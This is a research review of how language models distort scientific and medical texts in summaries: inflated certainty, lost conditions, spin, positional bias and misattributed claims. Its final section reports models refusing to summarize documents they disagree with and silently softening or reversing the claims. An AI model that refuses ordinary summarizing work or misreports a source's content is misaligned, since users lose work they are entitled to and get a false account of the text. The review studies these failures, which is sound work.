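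The prompt for paraphrasing scientific findings told models not to copy phrases from the source, which may have raised the rates. A model that followed this rule had to replace a phrase such as "these results suggest" with another of equal strength, and a slight mismatch would count as a distortion. The prompt for paraphrasing X-ray sentences had no such rule, which may be one reason fewer of them changed. Belem and colleagues propose that the difference arises because models may have been trained on similar scientific claims but have no prior information about an individual patient. Instructions to preserve certainty reduced the changes to scientific sentences but did not eliminate them.

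The choice of sentences could also make inflation more common than deflation. A model can hardly make a heavily hedged sentence less certain or a flat assertion more certain, so if a sample contained mostly hedged sentences, a model that changed certainty at random would appear to inflate it. To test this, the researchers had the judge compare the source sentences with one another, ranked them by certainty and looked at the bottom and top quarters separately. All the models except GPT-5.4 nano inflated 50% to 75% of the least certain scientific sentences, whereas the models deflated 20% to 50% of the most certain ones. Since the two groups were the same size, limited room at either end of the scale does not explain the whole imbalance.

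Claude and Gemini overstated about 20% of even the most certain scientific sentences. In one paraphrase, Gemini changed "we show that" to "our analysis proves that" in a paper's claim that a single meal had a lasting effect.

Shorter rewrites tended to be more inflated, which is consistent with models deleting hedges to save space. But several models still inflated about half of their news rewrites that were within one word of the source's length.

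### Comparison with human-written news

SPICED, the dataset of scientific findings, also contains sentences from published news stories that report the same findings. The judge found a change in certainty in 23.9% of these human-written sentences, compared with 44.3% to 75.3% of the models' news rewrites.

Belem and colleagues treat this only as a rough check on size, because the journalists and the models did different tasks. Each model was told to turn one sentence into one sentence of news. The journalists were writing whole stories, and may have drawn on other parts of the paper or had editorial aims that affected the wording. The researchers leave it to future work to give people and models the same findings and instructions in a controlled study.

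The human rate also varies with the method. Wührl and colleagues had people with a degree in a relevant field rate the certainty of findings from the same dataset and of the news sentences and tweets that reported them. Certainty changed in 60% of their pairs. It rose in 33% of the news pairs and 44% of the pairs from computer science. The raters scored each text separately on a four-point scale, and any difference between the two scores counted as a change. Because the raters agreed so little, two texts of equal certainty would often receive different scores. The researchers also left out pairs with almost identical wording, which raises the rate further. The 60% is therefore not a suitable baseline for the models. The 23.9% is more useful here only because the same judge scored the models.

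### Larger models

The five models in the main experiment were mostly small or inexpensive. Belem and colleagues also tested larger models from three of the developers on news rewriting and X-ray paraphrasing. This table shows the news results as percentages of all rewrites. The rate of deflation is the total minus the published rate of inflation.

| Model | Any change | Inflated | Deflated |
|---|---|---|---|
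| GPT-5.4 nano | 44.3 | 23.2 | 21.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 39.5 | 15.1 | 24.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.1 | 15.1 | 31.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 49.6 | 25.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.8 | 40.1 | 26.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7 | 31.7 | 24.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 75.3 | 48.6 | 26.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5 | 49.9 | 19.6 |

The totals combine sentences made more certain (inflated) and less certain (deflated), and the mix varies by model. Larger Claude models inflated fewer sentences than smaller ones but deflated about as many. Gemini 3.5 Flash inflated about as many as its smaller relative and deflated fewer. GPT-5.4 changed slightly more sentences than GPT-5.4 nano, but it made them less certain twice as often as more certain. So not every model tends to overstate, at least in this task, and a model with a total CD of 46% can mostly understate.

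Larger models did not consistently do better on X-ray sentences. GPT-5.4 mini changed 11%, GPT-5.4 changed 19%, and all three Claude models changed between 27% and 29%. GPT-5.4 mini had the lowest total on both tasks, but it was also the judge, so it might have favored its own wording. The classifier trained on human ratings also ranked it ahead of GPT-5.4 nano, which makes that explanation less likely.

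### Whole abstracts

Rewriting one sentence differs from summarizing a paper, so a further experiment used whole abstracts. The five original models paraphrased 500 of them and also summarized each one in a single sentence. The abstracts covered psychology, health, biology, biomedicine and environmental science, and they dated from 2020, when people almost certainly still wrote them. Because a summary can merge or omit claims, the judge first identified the claims that appeared in both the abstract and the model's version, then compared how certain each claim sounded in the two texts.

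Certainty changed in 15% to 25% of these matched claims. That is lower than for single sentences, but the changes went much more consistently upward:

| Model | Claims changed (%) | Claims inflated (%) | Ratio of inflation to deflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 15.0 | 11.3 | 3.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.8 | 21.0 | 11.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24.8 | 22.7 | 10.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 18.4 | 15.8 | 6.3 |
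| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.8 | 12.3 | 3.6 |

These figures are the study's most relevant to readers of research summaries, but they are also among its least reliable. No human ratings support the method, and the judge may match the wrong claims before it compares them. For X-ray reports, where only 2% to 5% of sentences changed, the researchers tested the method on 160 pairs with known changes, but they also used those pairs to refine the judge's prompt. They did no such test for abstracts. The published rates also combine paraphrases with one-sentence summaries, so they do not show whether summarizing is worse than paraphrasing. The measure covers only claims that survive, so a summary that omits a tentative finding does not count as distorting it.

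### Repeated rewriting

A text may pass through several models before anyone reads it. A researcher might use one to polish an abstract, and a reader might use another to summarize it. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) had found that small changes in wording and facts accumulate when models repeatedly translate a text, but it did not measure certainty. Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase its own output, for five rounds in all. They compared every version with the original.

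For scientific sentences, most of the distortion appeared in the first round, and the rates then leveled off. For X-ray sentences, the share that became less certain than the source stayed roughly flat, while the share that became more certain kept rising. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the X-ray sentences more certain after one round and 40% after five. In one chain, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present". X-ray sentences that had become more certain than the source rarely changed back, whereas those that had become less certain were more likely to switch direction.

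The X-ray sources contained 4.84 expressions of uncertainty per 100 words, compared with 1.54 in the scientific findings, so each round had more of them to weaken. Belem and colleagues do not claim that this difference explains the result, because the two fields differ in many other ways.

Certainty can level off when a model summarizes a text repeatedly. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) wrote ten short texts about artificial sweeteners and weight, with the same facts but different levels of assertiveness. They ran each text through 100 separate chains of 100 steps, asking Gemini 3.0 Flash at each step for the important parts of the message to pass on to another AI agent. The originals scored between 2.4 and 7.2 for assertiveness on a scale from 0 to 10. After 100 steps, all ten averaged close to 4.4. The hedged texts had gained 0.5 to 1.8 points and the assertive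 ones had lost 1.3 to 2.6.

This result comes from one model and one subject, but it is compatible with the X-ray chains. If models pull every text toward the same moderate level of confidence, whether a text becomes more or less certain depends on how certain it was at the start. Ghafouri and Ferrara's assertive texts used phrases such as "irrefutable fact", which a research paper would seldom contain. Careful papers are more likely to start out hedged, and repeated rewriting makes hedged claims sound more certain.

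Text can also lose particular hedges while its wording stays moderate overall. In another experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara passed a 195-word news article along chains in which it shrank to about 50 words. Its hedges typically disappeared after one step, while the city's name survived in every chain. The researchers tracked only two hedges, one of them a councilman's warning that a budget was "likely to increase". The request for "the important parts" also encouraged cuts.

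Hedges have also become rarer in some of the papers that models summarize. *SciZoom* (2026) compared machine-learning abstracts from before and after language models became widely used. Words such as "may", "suggest" and "likely" fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, a drop of 22.8%, while assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "outperform" barely changed. The drop could be due to researchers letting models edit their abstracts, or to a change in the field's style or in the kind of work that conferences accept.

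## Conditions and limitations left out

A summary can also mislead through what it omits, even if it states every claim it includes with the right scope and certainty. Any summary has to omit nearly everything. The 44,946 machine-learning papers in *SciZoom* average 12,263 words, their abstracts average 177, and the one-sentence summaries that some authors supply average 20. Conditions are easy to cut because they take up space without adding a finding. In the faithful 18-word sentence about veltamine, the condition "if they take no other sedative" is six words long. Cutting it makes the sentence easier to read but also makes the drug sound more useful.

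### A diabetes trial in one sentence

Peters and Chin-Yee discuss a trial of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, in young people with type 2 diabetes. The abstract stated its conclusion in 43 words. LLaMA 3.3 70B needed only 18 to call dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood sugar control in this group. The age group and the disease survived, but the model's sentence lost five other details:

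- the dose, which was 0.75 or 1.5 mg once a week
- the comparison, which was with a placebo
- the period, which was 26 weeks
- the background treatment, since patients took the drug with or without metformin or basal insulin
- the lack of any effect on body mass index (BMI)

The last of these is a result rather than a condition, but it limits what a reader should expect from the drug. The model also called the drug "safe", though the conclusion contains no equivalent claim.

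A simple calculation illustrates how easily a summary can lose at least one condition. Suppose that a source attaches five conditions to a finding and that each has a 0.9 probability of surviving, independently of the others. The probability that all five survive is

$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59,$$

so 41% of summaries would lose at least one, even though only one condition in ten disappears overall. For all five to survive in 90% of summaries, each would have to survive about 98% of the time.

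These probabilities are invented, and real losses are unlikely to be independent. For example, a model with room for only one short sentence may drop all five conditions together. All five would survive in 90% of summaries if the losses always coincided, and in 50% if no summary ever lost more than one.

A check for contradictions would not catch these losses. "Dulaglutide is effective" does not contradict "dulaglutide was superior to placebo through 26 weeks". A careful classifier would label this pair "neutral", meaning that the longer text neither contradicts nor fully supports the shorter one. For each of five models, including DeepSeek-R1, *SciZoom* used an automatic classifier to compare abstracts written by the model with its one-sentence summaries. The classifier labeled at most 0.4% of the pairs as contradictions and between 4.5% and 10.2% as neutral, but the published figures do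 not show how many of the neutral pairs had lost a condition.

### Caveats that never reach the abstract

Models often work from abstracts because the full papers are behind paywalls, so their summaries cannot include caveats that appear only in the full text. Some papers contain few caveats even in the full text. *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (2026) cites an earlier finding that 27% of biomedical papers do not discuss their limitations.

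Machine learning abstracts now compress more text. Papers in *SciZoom* averaged 9,441 words before ChatGPT's release and 13,940 after, while the average abstract stayed at 177 words. Each word of an abstract therefore stood for about 53 words of the paper before and about 79 after. Over the same period, hedging words fell by 22.8% overall. They also fell within two major conferences, by 31.1% at NeurIPS and 20.7% at ICLR, so the overall drop does not merely reflect a different mix of conferences.

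*SciZoom* tentatively attributes the drop in hedging words to language models, because assertive words did not become more common, as they should have if the field's norms had changed. But human writers could also stop using "may" without using "prove" more often. A count of hedging words also cannot show whether authors mention fewer of the conditions a result depends on, such as the dataset or model size.

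Thelwall found that claims tend to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion. This finding avoids the problem of comparing different periods because it compares sections of the same papers. GPT-OSS 120B rated the strength of the main claim in the abstract, discussion and conclusions of 14,149 articles from eight MDPI journals, and the discussion had the lowest average in six of them. A model given only the abstract may therefore get a stronger version of the claim than one also given the discussion.

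Thelwall did not compare these scores with human ratings, reasoning that a model's answers to users depend on how the model interprets the text. But the model rated all three sections in response to one prompt, and it might have scored discussions lower because it associates that section with caution. The study also covers only one model and one publisher.

### Spin in medical abstracts

Some abstracts play down or leave out a disappointing result. Medical researchers call it "spin" when reporting makes a treatment sound more beneficial than the evidence supports. Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, cite earlier research that found spin in about 60% of abstracts from a sample of randomized trials whose main result was not statistically significant. They tested how spin affected 22 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several trained on medical texts.

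One study used 30 abstracts of cancer trials that contained spin, together with neutral versions written for an earlier study. One pair described a technique that doctors might add to colposcopy, an examination of the cervix. The original abstract emphasized women with mildly abnormal test results. The technique raised the detection rate in this group from 11.4% to 14.4%, which the abstract called clinically meaningful. The neutral version gave the rates for all the women, 21.8% with the technique and 19.9% without, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4o Mini rated the likely benefit to patients, on a scale from 0 to 10, at 7 after reading the original and 3 after reading the neutral version.

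On average, the 22 models rated the benefit 3.38 points higher when the abstract contained spin, compared with 0.71 points higher for human experts in the earlier study. Many of the models could recognize spin when asked. The models classified 67% of the abstracts correctly on average, where guessing would give 50%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 97%. But every model was more affected by spin than the experts, including those that classified more than 80% correctly.

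Yun and colleagues also asked the models to summarize each abstract in plain language for a ten- or eleven-year-old. Three of the models, but no people, then rated the treatments from the summaries alone. Summaries of abstracts with spin scored 2.47, 3.59 or 4.32 points higher for benefit, depending on which model did the rating. The summaries had therefore kept the spin, although the researchers could not tell whether the models had amplified it.

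The size of the effect is uncertain. In a second experiment with 150 abstracts on orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity, the average difference was 1.99 points for the abstracts themselves and between 0.80 and 1.70 for the summaries. GPT-4o wrote the neutral versions this time, which the researchers think made the differences smaller.

If the abstract leaves out the disappointing result, a faithful summary of it has to leave the result out too. But one of the breast cancer abstracts reports that the difference in its main outcome was not significant (p = 0.43), then concludes that the new treatment was "at least as effective" as the old one and represents another option for patients. A model that repeats this conclusion without the result is responsible for the omission. The ratings cannot show whether the abstract or the model left the result out.

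### Caveats in the middle of a long document

A model given the full paper sees more of its caveats, but may not use every part of a long text equally well. Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, had models including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B summarize collections of documents and papers divided into sections. An automatic checker scored how faithful each summary was to each part of the source. Scores tended to be highest for the beginning and end and lowest for the middle. When the researchers rearranged the documents, summaries were less faithful if the most important documents were in the middle.

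Input length also affected how faithful the summaries were. As Wan and colleagues added documents, the summaries became less faithful at first, but they improved again beyond a certain length because the models concentrated on the end of the text.

These scores measure whether a summary represents a passage correctly, but a model can also drop a caveat by not using the passage at all. *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization* (2025) comes closer to measuring that. The study had models extract the passages that supported their summaries, then located those passages in the source. Before further training, every model drew too little from the middle of the source, even though the material behind the reference summaries was spread evenly throughout it in all but one of the datasets.

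The effect on limitations probably depends on the paper's format. In a medical paper, limitations usually come near the end of the discussion. In a machine-learning paper, they often come just before the references and a long appendix, so they are closer to the middle of the file.

A caveat's position in the summary may also matter. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) found that summaries tended to become less faithful towards the end. In short summaries by three of the four models, the decline was similar whether the source had 1,000 or 8,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that models process). Limitations placed last would therefore fall where these models made the most mistakes, although the researchers did not examine limitations separately. All three studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may handle long texts better.

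### Caveats lost when a model merges summaries

If a document is too long for a model to read at once, software can divide it into sections, have the model summarize each one, and then have it combine the summaries. This method, called hierarchical merging, can separate a finding from its conditions. Suppose the methods section of the veltamine paper states that the trial excluded anyone who took another sedative, and the results section reports that patients fell asleep 11 minutes sooner. The model summarizes the methods without the results, so it can't tell which finding the exclusion affects. The exclusion is also missing from the text it uses to summarize the results. The model can connect the two only in the final step, and only if its summary of the methods included the exclusion.

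Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, warn that repeatedly merging summaries of a document's parts can amplify hallucinations. Giving Llama 3.1 models relevant source passages during merging worked better than ordinary merging on legal and narrative texts. Wan and colleagues found that summaries became less faithful when models merged partial summaries or read one part at a time and updated a running summary. Both studies measured faithfulness in general and did not count lost conditions.

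*FABLES* (2024), an early study of book summaries, provides direct evidence of omission. Kim, Chang and colleagues recruited 14 people who had already read recently published fiction to assess 130 summaries of 26 books. Five models wrote the summaries, reducing books that averaged about 121,000 tokens to about 600. The readers checked 3,158 separate claims and commented on each summary as a whole. They judged 91% of Claude 3 Opus's claims faithful, compared with 69% to 78% for the other models.

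The readers' comments were less favorable. Readers often complained that summaries left out important events, details and themes, and all five models had this problem. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest of the five, also gave too much space to the ends of books and too little to the beginnings. Checking a summary's claims one by one cannot reveal these problems, because it only tests what the summary includes.

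Merging cannot explain all of these omissions. Kim and colleagues gave Claude 3 Opus up to 180,000 tokens at a time, more than the length of the average book in the study, so it probably received many of the books whole. Omissions also affect summaries of research differently from summaries of fiction, because leaving out a condition can make the remaining sentence misleading, while leaving out a subplot makes the summary less complete.

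### Caveats that models add

Models do not always say less about limitations than people do. Colder Carras, Qureshi and colleagues (2026), in *Using Large Language Models to Summarize Evidence in Biomedical Articles*, compared short descriptions of 15 papers by two people and three versions of ChatGPT. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote theirs in August 2023, and GPT-5 wrote its set in September 2025. Two epidemiologists rated all 75 descriptions without being told who or what had written them, although one of them had produced the GPT-5 set himself. This table gives the percentage of descriptions with each feature:

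| Feature | Assessor | ChatGPT | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discusses the study's quality and its place in the literature | First | 73 | 27 |
| | Second | 80 | 10 |
| Contains no errors | First | 64 | 83 |
| | Second | 36 | 73 |

ChatGPT discussed quality and context much more often, without being specifically asked to. But the assessors counted these discussions even when they were wrong. In 6 of its 15 descriptions, GPT-5 warned of "selection bias" in review articles that had not searched the literature systematically. Colder Carras and colleagues agreed that this was a weakness but said the correct term was publication bias.

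A general warning like this does not replace the conditions the authors stated. If a model wrote that the dulaglutide trial "may be subject to bias", it would add a caveat but still leave out the 26 weeks and the placebo. The study does not show how often that happened. The assessors counted a claim as an error if the paper did not support it, so a lost condition would not necessarily count. They separately rated how well the descriptions covered the main points, and those ratings did not differ significantly between ChatGPT's descriptions and people's.

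### Which omissions mislead

Every summary leaves things out, so an omission is not in itself an error. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), experts valued clarifications such as "it is too premature to draw any definitive conclusion" and mentions of ongoing trials, but they did not want summaries to include trial doses that regulators had not approved.

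A useful test is whether a reader would act or believe differently with the caveat restored. Applied to the dulaglutide sentence, it separates details that a short summary can spare from those that it should keep:

| Restored detail | What it could change |
|---|---|
| 0.75 or 1.5 mg once a week | A doctor's prescription, but little for most other readers |
| Compared with a placebo | The belief that dulaglutide works better than other diabetes drugs |
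| Over 26 weeks | The belief that the trial showed a lasting benefit |
| With or without metformin or basal insulin | A doctor's view of whether the result covers patients already on these drugs |
| No effect on BMI | The hopes of a family that also wants the drug to reduce weight |

For a general reader, the comparison, the period and the BMI result matter most. One sentence can include all three: "Over 26 weeks, dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo in young people with type 2 diabetes but did not affect their BMI." It has 24 words, only six more than the model's version.

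Which conditions a summary should include depends on the reader, whom a model often knows little about. A doctor may need the dose even if a student writing an essay does not. It also depends on how much harm a mistake could do, so a condition that would change the treatment of a few patients may deserve space ahead of one that would slightly change many readers' impressions.

Researchers can also test this experimentally by giving one group a summary with the caveat and another group the same summary without it, then comparing what they believe or decide. The comparison of abstracts with and without spin was similar, although the neutral versions restored missing results and also changed some wording. In that comparison, the changes affected the experts less than the models. An omission that an expert can compensate for may therefore still mislead another model that uses the summary.

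Testing caveats one at a time can miss their combined effect. A reader who learns only that the trial lasted 26 weeks, or only that it compared dulaglutide with a placebo, may still favor dulaglutide over an older drug. A reader who learns both may decide the trial gives little reason to switch.

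## Quoted objections reported as the author's view

A summary can keep a claim's scope, certainty and conditions but still attribute it to the wrong person. Authors mention many claims without endorsing them, including rival theories, common misunderstandings and objections they are about to answer.

### How authors mark claims they do not hold

Writers have several ways to show that a claim is not their own. The examples below are about veltamine, the invented drug that helped patients fall asleep 11 minutes sooner.

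| Signal | Example | What the author asserts |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation or report | Brandt writes that insurers should wait for a cheaper version. | That Brandt wrote this |
| "One might think" | One might think that 11 minutes is worthless. | That the thought is tempting, and usually that it is wrong |
| Concession | Admittedly, 11 minutes is a small gain, but the older pills cause falls. | Both halves, with more weight on the second |
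| Supposition for refutation | Suppose that 11 minutes is worthless. Then the older pills, which save no more time, are worthless too. | Only that the second statement follows from the first |
| Dialogue | "Eleven minutes is nothing," says the skeptic. | Nothing, unless the author sides with the skeptic elsewhere |
| Heading | "The case against veltamine", above several paragraphs of criticism | That critics make this case |

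A concession differs from the other signals because the author accepts the conceded point. A summary that reports only "the author considers 11 minutes a small gain" is accurate but may leave readers thinking the author opposes the drug.

The frame, meaning the wording that shows whose claim it is, can also be close to the claim or far from it. "Brandt writes that" is in the same sentence as the claim, so anyone who copies the whole sentence copies the frame too. A heading can apply to several paragraphs that never repeat it. In a dialogue or a labeled caricature, such as those in one long post about AI alignment, an author may write whole paragraphs in the voice of someone who is mistaken.

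### From a forceful sentence to "the author argues"

Here is part of an invented essay by Harlow, who wants veltamine to replace older sleeping pills:

> **The case against veltamine**
>
> Patients could gain eleven minutes by putting their phones away, and no responsible doctor would prescribe a new drug for so little.
>
> The drug is also expensive. Brandt, an economist, calculates that it would cost three times as much as the older pills, and she recommends that insurers wait for a cheaper version.
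>
> **What this case leaves out**
>
> The critics compare veltamine with no drug, but most of these patients already take an older sleeping pill, and those pills cause falls. Veltamine should replace them, even though it saves little time.

Harlow states the objection in the first paragraph as strongly as a critic would and answers it two paragraphs later. The first paragraph has no phrase like "critics say" or "one might think", so only the heading and the later reply show that Harlow disagrees.

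A summarizer could misreport the essay in three steps:

1. It selects the claim that no responsible doctor would prescribe the drug, because this is the most forceful sentence in the passage.
2. It leaves out the heading, which is not part of the sentence.
3. It adds a subject, because a summary of an essay normally names the person who holds a view. Harlow wrote the essay, so the sentence becomes "Harlow argues that no responsible doctor would prescribe veltamine for so small a benefit."

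The summary stays close to the source's wording but attributes to Harlow the opposite of the essay's conclusion. A language model can make this error without working through these steps one by one, because any process that selects sentences and rewrites them separately can produce it. The risk probably grows when software splits a long document so that the objection and the reply are in different parts.

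### Four attribution errors

Summaries of Harlow's essay could get its attributions wrong in four ways:

| Error | Summary | What the essay does |
|---|---|---|
| An objection credited to the author | Harlow argues that no responsible doctor would prescribe veltamine. | Harlow states this objection in order to answer it. |
| The author's claim presented as disputed | Older sleeping pills allegedly cause falls. | Harlow asserts this without reservation. |
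| A third party's view credited to the author | Harlow recommends that insurers wait for a cheaper version. | Harlow reports this as Brandt's recommendation. |
| The author's paraphrase presented as the opponent's own words | Brandt calls veltamine "an expensive lullaby". | The phrase is Harlow's, and Brandt may never have used it. |

Crediting an objection to Harlow reverses the essay's position, so a reader might notice that it clashes with the rest of the summary. A reader is less likely to notice if Brandt's advice to insurers is credited to Harlow, because someone could favor veltamine and still want a lower price. Putting Harlow's paraphrase of Brandt in quotation marks is mainly unfair to Brandt, since authors tend to describe their opponents' views less kindly than the opponents would.

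Few studies appear to have measured these errors directly in summaries of research. Peters and Chin-Yee code for broader claims, and Belem and colleagues use a judge model to look for changes in certainty, so neither method records a change in who holds a claim. A check that only confirms that each claim appears somewhere in the source would also accept the sentence about responsible doctors.

Human raters may not agree on such sentences either. In *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), professional linguists examined 770 sentences from meeting summaries and judged 131 ambiguous, meaning that a reader could reasonably call the sentence faithful or unfaithful depending on interpretation. About a third of these, roughly 45, were classed as ambiguous because of context, meaning that they were correct but out of context. An objection resembles these sentences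 when the summary omits that the author was quoting it, although the study did not count misattributed objections separately.

The nearest evidence comes from tasks that require part of the same skill, such as recognizing a quoted claim or remembering who said what.

### Using words and mentioning them

Philosophers distinguish using words from mentioning them. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas", while "Dan said 'bananas'" mentions it. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues tested whether OpenAI models could make this distinction in social media posts in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024). They paired hateful or false statements with replies that challenged them, such as one saying it is inaccurate to call a vaccine "an experimental gene therapy". The models had to decide whether each text used the harmful claim or only mentioned it.

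GPT-4 misclassified mention as use, treating quoted words as the writer's own view, in 20.0% of the replies to hate speech and 23.4% of the replies to misinformation. It misclassified use as mention in only about 4% of the original statements. GPT-3.5 Turbo misclassified 8.1% of the replies to misinformation, but it classified half of the false statements as mentions, so it was less accurate overall.

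How much these errors affect a summary depends on which claims it includes. Suppose a model misreads 23.4% of mentioned claims as endorsed and 3.9% of endorsed claims as mentioned, as GPT-4 did with misinformation. If an essay contains 90 endorsed claims and 10 mentioned ones, the model will attribute about 89 claims to the author, and 2.6% of those attributions will be wrong. If the model tends to select forceful sentences for its summary, and half of the claims it selects are mentioned ones, about 20% of its attributions will be wrong. These mixes of claims are invented, but they show how a test on every sentence of a paper could make misattribution look rarer than it is in summaries.

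Gligorić and colleagues also had the models classify the posts as harmful or harmless. The models made fewer mistakes when a reply to misinformation openly condemned it with words such as "fake" or "lies". Scholars usually disagree more mildly, for example by writing that an argument "overlooks" something. GPT-4 wrongly labeled 25.0% of the replies with quotation marks as misinformation, compared with 9.8% of those without. The researchers had expected this because people who quote word for word tend to repeat more severe language.

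These results are now mainly of historical interest. The models are old, and the posts were short and often about subjects on which safety training may make models cautious. The researchers also asked directly about use and mention, whereas a summarizer has to distinguish them without being asked, though it may have a whole essay to work from.

### Crediting beliefs to the right person

Tests of belief attribution in short texts are more reassuring. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) tested 15 models on questions about facts, knowledge and belief. When questions involved two named people, the models, excluding one with unusual results, credited a belief to the right person about 97% of the time if it was true and 92% if it was false. They did much worse when the belief was the user's. When a user stated a false belief and then asked whether he or she held it, the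 models said yes only 54.4% of the time.

The published version of the study covered 24 models and 13,000 questions. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), a press release from the journal's publisher, models released since GPT-4o in May 2024 were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one. For third-person statements such as "Mary believes that...", the newer models' accuracy fell by only 1.6% when the belief was false, compared with 15.5% for older models.

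A summary of Harlow's essay has to attribute views to two third parties, Harlow and Brandt, and newer models handle this kind of attribution well. But a phrase like "Mary believes that" names the believer directly before the belief. Harlow's first paragraph has no such phrase, and the study does not test whether a model would connect the paragraph with its heading.

Later work found that phrasing explains much of the trouble models have with users' beliefs. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) gave ten openly available models 1,000 statements, half of them false, and introduced each with 18 different phrases. The correct answer was always that the user held the stated attitude, whether or not the statement was true. With "I vaguely remember", average accuracy was 50 percentage points lower on false statements than on true ones.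 With "I seriously doubt", it was 14 points higher on false statements.

Nguyen and Salim attribute the errors to task confusion, in which a model checks whether a statement is true when asked whether the user believes it. In a sample of the models' written reasoning, the models checked the facts in 43% of answers. On false statements, these answers were correct 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the rest. Telling the models not to check facts raised average accuracy on false statements from 48.3% to 80.7% for the group of phrases that includes "I believe" and "I think", so the models could evidently do the task.

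A similar confusion could affect summaries. If a model judged whether a claim was plausible instead of whether the author endorsed it, it might attribute the objection to Harlow because many people would agree that 11 minutes is a small benefit. Authors who argue against a common opinion would then be most at risk of being misreported, since they often have to state that opinion before they reject it. Nguyen and Salim did not test summaries, third-party beliefs or the leading commercial models, so this is conjecture.

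### Court opinions and news stories

Court opinions pose a problem much like that of Harlow's essay. A judge often sets out each side's argument before accepting or rejecting it, and a lawyer needs to know which statements belong to the holding, the legal conclusion that decides the case. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three AI research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that search legal databases and write answers from the documents they find. The researchers describe errors in which tools credited a litigant's argument to the court.

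In the study's best-known result, Magesh and colleagues wrote more than 200 legal questions and found that the tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. They counted a response as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or falsely asserted that a source supported a claim. The percentages include invented rules and outdated law as well as misattributed arguments, so they do not measure how often the tools misattributed arguments.

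Legal tools' mistakes are better evidence of the kind of mistake to expect in research summaries than of how often to expect it. A legal tool often works with passages from several cases, and a passage may begin just after the words "the defendant argues that". Giving a model one complete paper avoids that problem, but a tool that answers questions from a library of papers may still have it.

News stories also mix several people's statements. Reddy, Elfardy and colleagues (2022), in *SUMREN*, found that reported statements made up 45% of the news articles they examined. Their test, built from 633 articles about 132 events, asks a model to summarize what one named person said about an event. Human raters scored GPT-3's summaries 2.76 out of 3 for factual consistency when it received the full articles, and 2.92 when it received only that person's statements, which other software had extracted.

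Jamie Yuccas, a television correspondent, reported on preparations for a solar eclipse in Oregon. When GPT-3 summarized the full article, it wrote that Yuccas expected the eclipse to be the most observed in history, which she had not said. Extraction did not remove every error of this kind. In the summary based on extracted text, GPT-3 wrote that the mayor had told Yuccas there would be minor inconveniences but that there was a good plan. This was Yuccas's own opinion, which she gave after quoting the mayor on a related point.

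Attributing statements is difficult partly because articles often refer to speakers as "she" or by surname alone. The extraction software identified the speaker exactly for only 18.8% of the test statements when it worked from nearby text, and for 69.8% when another program linked pronouns and partial names across the article. Current models are far better at following such references, so these scores are mostly historical. Attribution is also easier in news than in philosophy or theory in one respect, because journalists usually name the speaker of each statement, while an essay may raise an objection without attributing it to anyone in particular.

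None of these studies counted paraphrases that a model had turned into quotations.

### Assertions turned into allegations

The best evidence that models present an author's own claim as disputed comes from texts whose claims conflict with what the models learned in training. For *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of short documents, averaging 264 words. Each document presented a claim as the conclusion of a large study. The two documents in a pair were identical except that one made a claim that models accept and the other made a conflicting claim. The researchers asked 22 model versions from eight families to summarize the documents, and a judge model classified the summaries.

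Every model was less faithful when summarizing documents it would be expected to disagree with. The difference ranged from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points when the prompt only asked for a summary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest difference. About 99% of its summaries were faithful for accepted claims, compared with 66.7% for conflicting ones.

The totals combine very different failures. The researchers counted a summary as unfaithful if it changed "confirmed" to "claims" or "alleges", inserted a word such as "debunked", or added a correction without clearly separating it from the summary. They also counted refusals and summaries that reversed the claim without warning. On documents about health misinformation, scientific misinformation and social bias, Claude refused in 46.6% of cases and reversed the claim in 1.3%. One version of Tulu-3 70B, an open model, reversed the claim in 46.9% of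 cases and softened it in 4.9%. Users can at least see a refusal, but a reader of a reversed summary would learn the opposite of what the document said.

Softening was much more common with real texts. Zahraei and colleagues had seven models summarize 328 social media posts containing health misinformation. When the models were simply asked for a summary, between 37.2% and 45.7% of each model's summaries were unfaithful, usually because they weakened the wording. Only 2 of 4,592 responses reversed the claim, including responses in which the model reasoned first.

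Some of this softening may be defensible. "The post claims that" can express doubt, but it can also show whose claim it is, and a summarizer who repeats that a false claim has been "confirmed" may seem to endorse it. "The post says that a study confirmed" avoids both problems because it keeps the claim as strong as the original and attributes it to the post.

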